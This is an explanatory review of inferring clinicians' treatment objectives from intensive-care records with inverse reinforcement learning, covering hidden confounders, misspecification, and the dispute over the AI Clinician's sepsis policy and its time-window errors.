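# Inferring treatment objectives from clinicians' recorded decisions

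## How an objective is inferred from treatment records

Hospitals keep an electronic health record for each patient, which holds measurements, test results, drugs given, staff notes and how the patient fared. Since the 2010s, researchers have used computers to learn treatment rules from these records. Some have also inferred clinicians' objectives, such as how much weight they put on survival relative to a drug's side effects, by treating thousands of recorded decisions as evidence of what the clinicians wanted. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Clinicians also act on information missing from the records, which is a problem throughout the subject.

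Most of this research uses records from intensive care, which treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors and nurses take readings around the clock, so the records are dense. Doctors there also make many decisions with few trials to guide them. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* that 9% of intensive-care treatment recommendations rest on randomised trials, and that many patients may be too ill to enter one. The usual data source is MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Its third version covers about 43,000 patients between 2001 and 2012, and a fourth has followed.

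These studies repeatedly examine sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection makes its own organs fail. Blood pressure often drops, and the organs get too little blood. Doctors can run fluid into a vein to fill the circulation, or give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Both can do harm, since excess fluid collects in the lungs and narrowed vessels can deprive the fingers or gut of blood. Doctors have to decide how much of each to give, then reassess a few hours later when the patient's condition has changed.

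### States, policies and rewards

A chain of decisions of this type fits a standard piece of mathematics, the Markov decision process. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, give its parts a clinical reading, with the clinician as the one who acts:

- The state s is the patient's condition at one time. In practice it is the set of recorded variables that the analyst chooses to describe the patient: age, blood pressure, laboratory values and so on.
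- The action a is a treatment, such as a dose of vasopressor.
- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will next be in state s′. It stands for the patient's own biology.
- The reward function r(s, a) is the objective in numerical form, a score for each state, or for each state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state. It resembles a clinical protocol, though it can take in far more detail about the patient. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of rewards over the whole stay, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for somewhat less. To find it, researchers use a quantity called Q. For the best policy, Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from giving treatment a now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

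Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the highest Q available in the next state)

A doctor who wanted exactly what r rewards, and who never slipped, would pick the action with the highest Q every time.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, do not consider this very restrictive, because an analyst can include a summary of the patient's history in the state. However, that summary can include only observations that were recorded.

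Researchers put this apparatus to three different uses, on the same data, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches stored data for the policy that maximises it, with no new trials on patients. Weng and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, did this for blood sugar in 5,565 sepsis patients from MIMIC. Their reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. They estimated that deaths would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors kept blood sugar in the ranges the policy recommended. Such estimates come from off-policy evaluation, which judges a new policy using data collected under the clinicians' policy. The best-known system of this type, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis. In such work, the researchers set the objective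 rather than the doctors.

Imitation learning trains a model to predict the clinician's action from the patient's state, without inferring an objective. Researchers usually grade the model by action matching, the share of held-out decisions in which its preferred action is the same as the clinician's.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from clinicians' recorded decisions and infers a reward function under which they would be optimal or nearly optimal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for inferring the reward rather than copying the policy because the reward is the most compact and transferable description of a task. When circumstances change, because a new drug arrives for instance, a copied policy is out of date, but anyone who knows the reward can compute a new one. A second motive in medicine is to learn what doctors are trying to do. This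 descriptive use matters most here, and it is more demanding because a reward function that is wrong about what doctors wanted may still produce a tolerable policy.

### The Boltzmann choice model

To get from actions back to rewards, an analyst needs some theory of how rewards turn into actions. The simplest theory is that clinicians always take the best action. It is too brittle, because one odd decision at four in the morning would then rule out every sensible objective. Ramachandran and Amir's solution was to let the expert err, with costly errors rarer than cheap ones:

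P(a | s) is proportional to exp(αQ(s, a))

This is the Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same shape in physics. The number α expresses how reliably the expert picks the better action. At α = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as α grows the expert comes closer to never missing. When there are only two options, to treat or not to treat, the model reduces to one line:

ln(share treated / share untreated) = α × [Q(treat) − Q(do not treat)]

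For each candidate reward function, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded decisions, multiplies the result by a prior (how plausible that function seemed before anyone looked at the data), and compares the results across candidates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the model that gives these probabilities as the standard description of an expert.

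Ramachandran and Amir state two assumptions, that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that the expert's policy stays fixed over time. They take their definition of the problem from Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who posed it in 1998, and it adds a third assumption, that the analyst has measurements of the agent's sensory inputs. These are easy to get for a robot in a simulated maze, but nobody has them for a doctor at a bedside, so the analyst uses the health record instead.

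Even with perfect inputs, more than one reward function would fit the same decisions. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and in the Boltzmann model, doubling all rewards and halving α gives exactly the same probability for every choice. Rewards can also differ in more than scale and still produce the same behaviour. Riachi and colleagues explain that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step does not change the optimal policy, where Φ is any function of the patient's state. For example, Φ could be a score that rises as the patient's risk of death falls. A doctor who cares only about whether the patient leaves alive can therefore make the same decisions throughout their career as one who also takes satisfaction in each hour's improvement.

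Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert keeps steering back to one state. From there, the next step leads at random to that same state or to either of two others. This behaviour is consistent with the expert valuing the first state, but also with the expert valuing either of the other two and returning to the first in order to reach it.

Ng and Russell had already recognised this ambiguity in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal before proposing ways to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved that, for an expert whose policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's selection rule amounts to a particular prior, one that favours rewards near zero in most states. The choice of reward function therefore depends on a prior that the analyst supplies. Ramachandran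 and Amir's own method gives a probability distribution over reward functions, which makes the ambiguity explicit but does not remove it.

### A hundred patients with the same record

When several objectives fit the treatment records, the true one is still among them. An unrecorded clinical sign can cause a worse problem by ruling out the true objective, as an invented example with simple numbers shows.

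A hundred patients have identical records, but forty of them look grey and have cold hands. The clinician notices this, though nobody records it, and she gives a vasopressor to exactly those forty. Of the forty, 70% survive with the drug and 50% would have survived without it. The drug would slightly harm the other sixty, of whom 95% survive without it and 93% would have survived with it.

In her objective, survival has a weight w of 10 and the drug has a burden c of 0.5. There is only one decision to make, so the value of treating is w times the difference in survival, minus c. This is 10 × 0.20 − 0.5 = +1.5 for a grey patient and 10 × (−0.02) − 0.5 = −0.7 for any other patient. She treats only the grey patients, and 85 of the 100 patients survive. All 100 of her decisions are correct according to her objective.

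Now an analyst opens the records. All hundred patients are in the same state. The clinician treated 40% of them, apparently without a pattern. Of the treated, 70% survived, and of the untreated, 95%, so the drug seems to cost 25 points of survival. The analyst writes down the Boltzmann equation:

ln(0.4/0.6) = α[w × (difference in survival) − c]

The left side is −0.405. With α set to 1, the one equation has two unknowns, w and c, so the analyst has to fix one of them. If the analyst happens to fix c at its true value of 0.5, the equation gives w = −0.38, which would mean that the clinician mildly prefers her patients to die. If the analyst instead fixes w at its true value of 10, the equation gives c = −2.1, which would mean that she likes giving the drug for its own sake.

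The most obvious possible source of the error is the comparison of survival rates. Greyness is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment chosen and the patient's outcome. It makes a helpful drug appear to reduce survival because the sickest patients are the ones who get it. A randomised trial in these hundred patients would remove this confounding and give the true average effect, 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 2 = +6.8 percentage points. Replacing −0.25 with 0.068 in the equation, with c still at 0.5, gives a survival weight of 1.4.

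The corrected survival weight has the right sign but is a seventh of the true weight. The corrected objective also conflicts with all forty decisions to give the drug. A clinician who weighed survival at 1.4 and the burden at 0.5 would not treat even the grey patients, because 1.4 × 0.20 is 0.28, which is less than 0.5.

Correcting the outcome estimates does not recover the objective because the estimates were only half of the problem. A trial corrects the analyst's estimate of the drug's average effect, but the clinician decided according to whether each patient was grey, and she was sure each time. When the analyst fits the Boltzmann equation to her hundred confident decisions, it represents them as a single weak preference against the drug, and the fitted weights are ones that would produce that weak preference.

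The result also depends on α, which the analyst picked. Here are the same sums at α = 1 and α = 0.5:

| Effect of the drug on survival | α | Inferred w, if c = 0.5 | Inferred c, if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25 points (comparison in the record) | 1 | −0.38 | −2.1 |
| +6.8 points (average from a trial) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| −25 points (comparison in the record) | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| +6.8 points (average from a trial) | 0.5 | −4.6 | 1.5 |

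Halving α flips both signs in the third column. The confounded comparison now yields a plausible-looking weight of 1.2, and the correct trial result yields a negative weight, which implies that the clinician wants patients to die. Raising α increases the weight inferred from the trial's figure, but it levels off at about 7.4. It can't reach the true value of 10 because, on the true weights, treating the average patient is worth 10 × 0.068 − 0.5 = +0.18, so anyone who chose on averages would treat more than half of the patients, and she treated 40%.

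If somebody had charted the greyness, there would be two states, and she would always treat in one and never in the other. With c at 0.5, every weight above 2.5 would fit that behaviour. The true value would be back among the candidates and the absurd ones would be gone, though a weight of 3 would fit as well as one of 3,000. This is ordinary non-uniqueness, a less serious problem than excluding the true value.

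Offline reinforcement learning and imitation, the two other uses of the data, also fail here. With the clinician's exact objective and the recorded survival rates, offline reinforcement learning produces the rule "never treat", under which 77 patients survive. With the trial's average instead of the recorded rates, it produces "treat everyone", and about 84 survive. If an imitator gives the drug to a random 40% of patients, about 80 survive. An imitator that always makes the most likely choice, no drug, matches the clinician in 60% of cases. Under the clinician's own decisions, 85 patients survived. No rule that depends only on the recorded state can do as well, because it cannot identify the forty patients she treated.

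### What the record leaves out

Greyness is one of many bedside impressions, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe or whether he answers a question sensibly. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even the full set of variables they draw from MIMIC may omit bedside assessments and patient-specific context.

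The data the model receives may also omit the goals of care. A patient may have refused a ventilator, or the family and doctors may have agreed on comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. Without a record of that decision, a withheld drug looks like a judgment that the drug would not help.

Bed shortages can also affect a treatment decision without appearing in the patient's record. For example, a doctor may move a patient out of intensive care because someone sicker needs the bed.

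Recorded times can also differ from when events happened. If a nurse gives a drug at 3:10 and charts it at 4:00, a blood-pressure reading taken at 3:30 will appear to come before the drug. Such delays are routine, and they affect more than drug records. Clinicians take time to enter test orders, some laboratories don't run every test at night, and a diabetes diagnosis is dated when a doctor made it, which may be long after the disease began.

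These gaps cause different errors. Greyness and goals of care are related to both treatment and survival, so they bias both the outcome estimates and the choice model. A bed shortage may have little to do with how ill a given patient is, so the variation it causes in length of stay might even help someone estimate the effect of a longer stay. But someone inferring objectives will mistake the shortage for a preference for early discharge.

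Steinhardt and Evans (2017) anticipated this problem in general terms, without discussing medicine. They thought inverse reinforcement learning was a promising way for AI systems to learn human values, but they worried about misspecification, where the true process lies outside the set of models the analyst considers. They described three things an analyst can get wrong about the person being observed, and each has a clear counterpart in hospital treatment.

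An analyst can be wrong about which actions were open to the person. If the analyst believes an unavailable action was available, the person seems to have had a strong wish to avoid it, as in the bed shortage. The analyst can also be wrong about what the person knew. A plan that rests on extra knowledge looks irrational to an analyst who lacks it, and assuming the person knew more than they did also leads to mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An analyst who assumes full knowledge concludes that the person wanted a walk. The same mistake can occur in a clinic when a laboratory result is time-stamped before a decision but the doctor saw it only afterwards. Finally, the analyst can miss a long-term plan that extends past the period of observation. A doctor may accept a harder week in intensive care so that the patient can walk in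 six months, but the intensive-care record ends when the patient leaves the unit.

### Suspicion leaves traces

A doctor's impression of a patient can affect the record even if the doctor never writes it down. For example, a doctor worried by how a patient looks orders a test, and the record shows the time of the order.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how well laboratory test orders predict survival. They studied all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year, and tested how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. They could compare timing with results for 174 tests, and in 118 of them the hour, day and spacing of the orders predicted survival better than the results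 did.

White blood cell counts illustrate how this happens. Overall, as expected, patients with a normal count survived more often (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But when Agniel and colleagues split the tests by hour, patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a lower survival rate (85.4%) than patients with a low count (93.0%) or a high one (91.4%) at 4 p.m. Doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a bad sign even before the result is known. Similarly, patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test had a survival rate of 78.9%, far below that of patients with an abnormal count whose last test was a year or more earlier.

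Some of this is the difference between hospital inpatients and clinic patients, since the study mixes both. When the researchers controlled for the setting, only part of the effect of the hour disappeared. The signal is presumably weaker within a single intensive-care unit, where many tests run on a schedule. The direction of the finding still matters for inferring objectives. In the example of the hundred patients, the clinician might well have ordered an extra blood test for the forty grey ones. An analyst who included test orders in the state would then recover some of the greyness without seeing it.

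*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examines whether models that predict patients' outcomes learn about patients or about doctors. The researchers trained models on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The data included basic facts about the patient and the provider, plus the first day's charges, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests and an aspirin, but no test results or vital signs. The researchers compared these models with published ones that had the full record, including the clinical notes. They used the AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

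| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with good scores may only be picking up what the clinician already suspects. In their example, a doctor suspects a serious condition, orders a test for it, and is reassured by a normal result. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk, because it learned from the fact that the test was ordered.

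The comparison is looser than it appears in the table. The full-record models used data from two hospitals and the billing models used data from 973, and a patient who arrived half an hour before midnight contributed only half an hour of charges. Charges also reflect more than what doctors suspected, since a ventilator charge is good evidence about the state of a patient's lungs. The gap of 0.06 for deaths in hospital is not trivial. Still, the billing models, which used only a list of what doctors did, came surprisingly close to the models that also used descriptions of the patients' condition.

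Including test orders in the state gives inverse reinforcement learning some of the clinician's knowledge that the record otherwise lacks. But the clinician orders tests based on the same impression of the patient that leads her to treat. A model that predicts vasopressor use from a blood test order will match her actions well, but its inferred reward may wrongly represent the test itself as a reason for treatment.

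Sicker patients have longer records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' physical health scale had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. A study that includes only patients with complete data will therefore over-represent the very ill, and the objective inferred from its data will be an objective for treating them.

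### When good predictions hide a wrong objective

A badly wrong reward function can still predict actions well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a dull task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal and a few small errors elsewhere may well score lower, in which case action matching would favour the wrong model.

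They also ran a small simulation in which the noise term hid the model's error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. The standard model, which assumes she is rational apart from Boltzmann noise, assigned a very high probability by day six to her not caring about the paper. When she then finished it, that probability returned to roughly its starting value, and the model attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise. A rival model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring. In a model of clinicians' decisions, a low α can likewise account for whatever the recorded state fails to explain, which makes the doctors appear erratic.

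*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that all the usual models of behaviour, including Boltzmann, are much simpler than the real relation between what people want and what they do. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), reports that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These mathematical results show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in hospitals. In the example of the hundred patients, one missing observation was enough to make the inferred objective wrong.

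Benac and colleagues have tried to measure the problem. In their opening example, which is much like the one above, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else, but blood pressure is missing from the data. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, B appears better and a quarter of the decisions appear poor. The data are explained equally well if every decision was sound and the analyst lacks a variable, so Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors. Their method first fits the best ordinary reward function and holds it fixed. It then adds to each patient's rewards the smallest adjustment that makes the decisions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

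Benac and colleagues tested the measure in a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where they could hide variables on purpose. The average adjustment grew when more was hidden, as it should. With a single weak variable hidden, the ordinary method matched 93.7% of the simulated expert's decisions and the average adjustment was 0.54. With everything hidden except the month of treatment, the match fell to 87.9% and the adjustment rose to 1.65. The method does not identify what information is missing, and Benac and colleagues do not claim that it does. A large adjustment indicates missing information only if we assume that the doctors chose well. A careless doctor with a complete record could need as large an adjustment as a careful doctor who noticed something unrecorded, such as that the patient looked grey.

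## The AI Clinician and the dispute over its sepsis policy

Much of the research on learning sepsis treatment from records copies the design of the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used about 96,000 intensive-care admissions to compute doses of fluid and vasopressor, which they compared with the doses doctors had given.

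Komorowski and colleagues set the objective themselves, as patient survival at 90 days. Their work still matters to anyone who wants to infer doctors' objectives, because that also requires first defining the states, actions and moments of decision. Many others adopted their definitions, and much of the dispute over their policy is about those definitions.

### From records to doses

The AI Clinician's developers built the policy on MIMIC-III, which contains records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on eRI, a 3.3-million-admission database owned by the medical-device maker Philips. After exclusions, they had 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III and 79,073 from 128 intensive-care units in eRI.

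They excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. They had to identify these patients indirectly, as those who had been on a vasopressor, came off it by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours.

The method then goes as follows:

1. Divide each patient's record, up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour windows. Each window has 48 variables. Where a window contains several readings, take their average (heart rate, for example) or their sum (urine output). Where it contains none, carry the last reading forward for a limited time or estimate the value from similar patients.
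2. Group windows with similar values, using a standard clustering algorithm. This gives 750 groups, and each group is a state. Death and discharge are two further states.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, with one level for no drug and four for increasing doses. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
4. For each state and action, count how often patients moved to each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities. Leave out transitions that occur fewer than five times, so that the policy can't recommend something doctors almost never did.
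5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient survives 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between. The discount factor is 0.99 per window.
6. Find the best policy by policy iteration. Start with a random policy, calculate how good each action is if that policy is followed afterwards, switch every state to its best action, and repeat until nothing changes.

The clusters depend partly on chance, so Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each from a different random 80% of the Boston data. They kept the policy that looked safest on the remaining 20%, the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They then tested it on eRI, using survival to hospital discharge because 90-day survival was not available.

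### Fewer deaths where the doses matched

On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' policy in eRI had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI policy 84.5. The AI policy's estimate comes from importance sampling, which gives most weight to past patients whose doctors acted as the AI policy would. The AI policy would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and on average it recommended less fluid than patients received.

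These values imply a very large benefit. If we ignore the discount, 56.9 corresponds to 78% survival and 84.5 to 92%, so deaths would fall by almost two thirds. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed, so it would be surprising if changing the doses of two familiar treatments reduced deaths this much. The advantage depended on how they modelled the doctors. When they held the AI policy fixed and tried 500 versions of the doctors' policy, the AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound for 66.4% of them.

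Their other main result was that mortality was lowest among real patients whose doses matched the policy, and rose as the doses moved further from it in either direction. Patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. Wighton wrote in Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system could predict the best treatment strategy.

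The hundred patients from the previous section show why this comparison proves little. Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for their shared state. The clinician's decision matches the policy for the sixty patients who don't look grey, and 5% of them die. It differs for the forty who do, and 30% of them die. But if she had followed the policy for everyone, 77 patients would have survived instead of 85. A bad policy can do well in this comparison if its advice matches what doctors do for patients who are likely to recover anyway.

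The rise in mortality with the size of the mismatch has a similar weakness. Only patients on very large doses can be far above the recommended dose, and doctors give such doses to patients who are close to death. Mortality would probably rise with the excess over the dose recommended by almost any moderate policy.

### A critique and a reply

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the policy could harm patients and that its evaluation was unsound. They began with a figure in the original paper that compares several policies across the 500 models. In most models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They asked how not treating people with sepsis could be better on average.

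In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that evaluating a no-drug policy means discarding patients who received any drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They denied that the AI policy benefited in the same way, arguing that it would then mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

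The reply explains the odd result and shows that the AI policy doesn't amount to a no-drug policy. But it also concedes that the evaluation can rank a policy highly because of which patients it counts. The AI policy's high score would be convincing only if the patients the evaluation weighted most heavily were as sick as the rest, and the average dose doesn't establish that they were.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method, because the original code was not yet available to them. They used one-hour windows and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a death rate of about 30%.

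They then plotted one patient's blood pressure alongside the doctors' doses and the rebuilt policy's advice. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the patient's pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg, yet the policy advised no treatment. Jeter and colleagues concluded that the policy, despite its high estimated value, had failed to learn that low blood pressure calls for these drugs.

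Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single cherry-picked patient, and that the policy came from a different model trained on a small fraction of their data. Both objections are reasonable. Komorowski and colleagues also questioned why the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They thought external factors most probably explained this, and that the patient perhaps should have been excluded.

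They may well be right about this patient, but their explanation creates a difficulty for their own method. They explained the decision by something the plotted data did not show, such as an agreed limit on treatment, yet they did not claim to have excluded patients like this one from their own data. An algorithm that learns from thousands of records can't check the circumstances behind each strange decision.

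Ji, Oberst and colleagues later made the inspection of individual patients more systematic with a method called trajectory inspection, intended to let clinicians guide the design of these studies. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes it as selecting and visualising patient trajectories that may explain a policy's behaviour. A fixed way of selecting patients would help with the cherry-picking objection, and a clinician may notice a strange recommendation that an average score hides. However, the clinician still has only the recorded data unless someone checks the notes or asks the staff who were there.

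Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the transition probabilities fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues answered by simulating 2.5 million patient stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay lasted 14.51 windows, against 14.42.

This is a close fit, but it tests the model only under the doctors' policy, and a confounded model can pass that test and still be wrong about a policy that nobody followed. From the hundred patients, an analyst would build a model with 70% survival after treatment and 95% without. If a random 40% of patients are treated, as the record suggests the clinician did, the model predicts 85 survivors, exactly the number who did survive. If nobody is treated, it predicts 95 survivors, but only 77 would survive.

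To show that the AI Clinician was cautious, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, the policy recommends an action that doctors took at most 5% of the time. Doctors may have chosen these rare treatments for reasons missing from the data, and the survival estimates for them depend on relatively few patients.

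Komorowski and colleagues had better answers to several other criticisms. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of patients in eRI would have had sepsis, which they called absurd. Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that this calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of suspected infection, and that including them lowered the figure to about 10.4%. They had excluded many hospitals because those hospitals did not record infusion pump rates, which the study needed. They had also released their code in January 2019.

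They also accepted that their comparison of mortality with dose mismatch averages the mismatch over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match. They said the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients.

### Whose objective?

Part of the disagreement was about the objective. Jeter and colleagues complained that rewarding only survival ignored short-term aims, such as keeping blood pressure and urine output at healthy levels, which doctors balance against long-term outcomes. They argued that without these aims the policy could not learn the relation between the drugs and blood pressure.

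Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients. Trials had found no difference in mortality between different blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival. They thought doctors often balance short-term improvement and long-term survival badly, for example by giving too much fluid to raise blood pressure. They wrote that experienced clinicians frequently warn junior colleagues that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy.

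The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If blood pressure matters only because it affects survival, a sufficiently accurate model does not need a separate reward for it, because the transition probabilities should already reflect its effect. As the previous section explained, certain bonuses for intermediate progress also leave the best policy unchanged. But with limited data and coarse time windows, the model may miss the effect, and a reward for blood pressure could then help it learn a more sensible policy.

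If doctors care about blood pressure for its own sake, or follow a target out of habit, then a reward based only on survival misdescribes their objectives. Komorowski and colleagues could accept this because they wanted to improve on doctors' decisions, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer what doctors want. The AI Clinician's recommendations can differ from doctors' decisions because doctors made mistakes, wanted something besides survival, or had information the model lacked. Comparing the two policies cannot show which of these explanations apply.

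### When the response comes before the cause

Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with treatment within a single four-hour window. Jeter and colleagues argued that such a window would show a patient with normal pressure receiving a vasopressor, and that the policy might learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

Suppose a patient's hourly blood pressure readings between 8 a.m. and noon are 72, 50, 72 and 78 mmHg. The doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:10, just after the low reading. The average for the window is 68, which is above the recommended minimum of 65. In the data, the patient appears to have received a vasopressor despite having adequate blood pressure, but the average is adequate partly because the vasopressor raised it.

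This error affects inferred objectives as well as learned policies. Suppose the doctor treats only when pressure falls below 65. The data would appear to show her breaking this rule, and an analyst might conclude that she puts little weight on the drug's side effects or likes giving it for its own sake. A patient whose pressure stays low despite the drug is recorded as having had low pressure, received the drug and done badly. An algorithm could learn from these two cases to give the drug when pressure has recovered and withhold it when pressure is low.

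Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four-hour time steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise between having enough data and modelling rapid changes. Laboratory results are recorded at the time the blood was drawn, so the model had some results before the doctors did. In one test of timing in the original study, the researchers moved the results of slow laboratory tests four hours later in eRI, and the policy's estimated value barely changed, at 85.1. But they did not move the blood pressure readings, where the order of events is most likely to matter for a vasopressor.

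*Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper that later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, examined this kind of misalignment across the field. The Developments Today article *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* reports that the error led to overtreatment or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states in simulations. The usual evaluation can miss the problem because the test data contain the same misalignment as the training data. Once the researchers corrected the timing, the learned policy neither raised nor lowered mortality. Shengpu Tang of Emory University said the error affected most reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including the group's earlier work.

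The correction is to pair the patient's condition at the end of one window with the treatment in the next, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) does. This keeps a treatment's effects out of the state on which the treatment supposedly depended.

With long windows, though, the correction can also remove the doctor's reason for acting. In the invented example, the treatment given between 8 a.m. and noon would now be paired with the patient's condition at 8 a.m., before the pressure fell. The state would not include the reading of 50 that prompted the doctor to act, so an analyst would again see a vasopressor given to someone with normal pressure. Shorter windows reduce this problem.

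Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, with 5.9% mortality, and kept the rest of the method as similar as possible. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value can be read as the estimated percentage of patients who survive. The doctors' policy had a value of 94.09.

Because testing each policy on its own windows would give each a different test, they also converted the actions so that they could compare policies on the same data. The results below are for policies learned with a fixed model of the doctors' behaviour:

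| Window used for learning | Value on one-hour test data | Value on four-hour test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 | 94.87 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 | 94.87 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 | 94.92 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 | 94.37 |

The four-hour policy had the highest estimated value on one-hour data, but Sun and Tang considered that estimate less reliable because it effectively depended on only about 26 patients. They concluded that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows were the best and most stable overall. But when they trained a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour alongside the policy, the pattern changed, and more of the values fell below the doctors' level.

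The evidence for shorter windows is therefore modest. On one-hour data, even the better-supported estimates effectively rest on fewer than 50 patients each, and their confidence intervals overlap. On four-hour data, the first three policies are almost indistinguishable. Sun and Tang also found that the learned policies' treatments differed greatly from the doctors', which they thought might limit the policies' clinical use. Their experiments show that the window affects the policy but can't show which policy would save more patients.

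*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested policies in two simulators, a simple navigation task and a model of diabetes, where the policies' real performance is known. Converting irregular data to fixed intervals significantly worsened performance, and standard off-policy evaluation sometimes failed to detect the decline. The paper proposes three causes: fixed intervals can create sequences of events that never happened, distort how long effects appear to take, and make errors accumulate when the policy encounters unfamiliar situations.

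Few studies have tested such policies on patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only past data.

### The same pipeline as a standard test

Differences in how researchers prepare MIMIC data make their algorithms hard to compare. In *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas turned a version of the AI Clinician's model into a benchmark. Anyone can download its tables of states, transitions and rewards, and test an algorithm on them without access to patient records.

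The benchmark has 716 states and keeps the four-hour windows, the 25 dose combinations and the reward based only on 90-day survival. Choudhary and colleagues changed the discount factor to 1, so that the policy's value is the probability of survival. They also required an action to appear more than 20 times in a state, instead of 5, before estimating its effects. The higher threshold makes the estimates less noisy, but it can't remove confounding, because a biased comparison remains biased with more patients.

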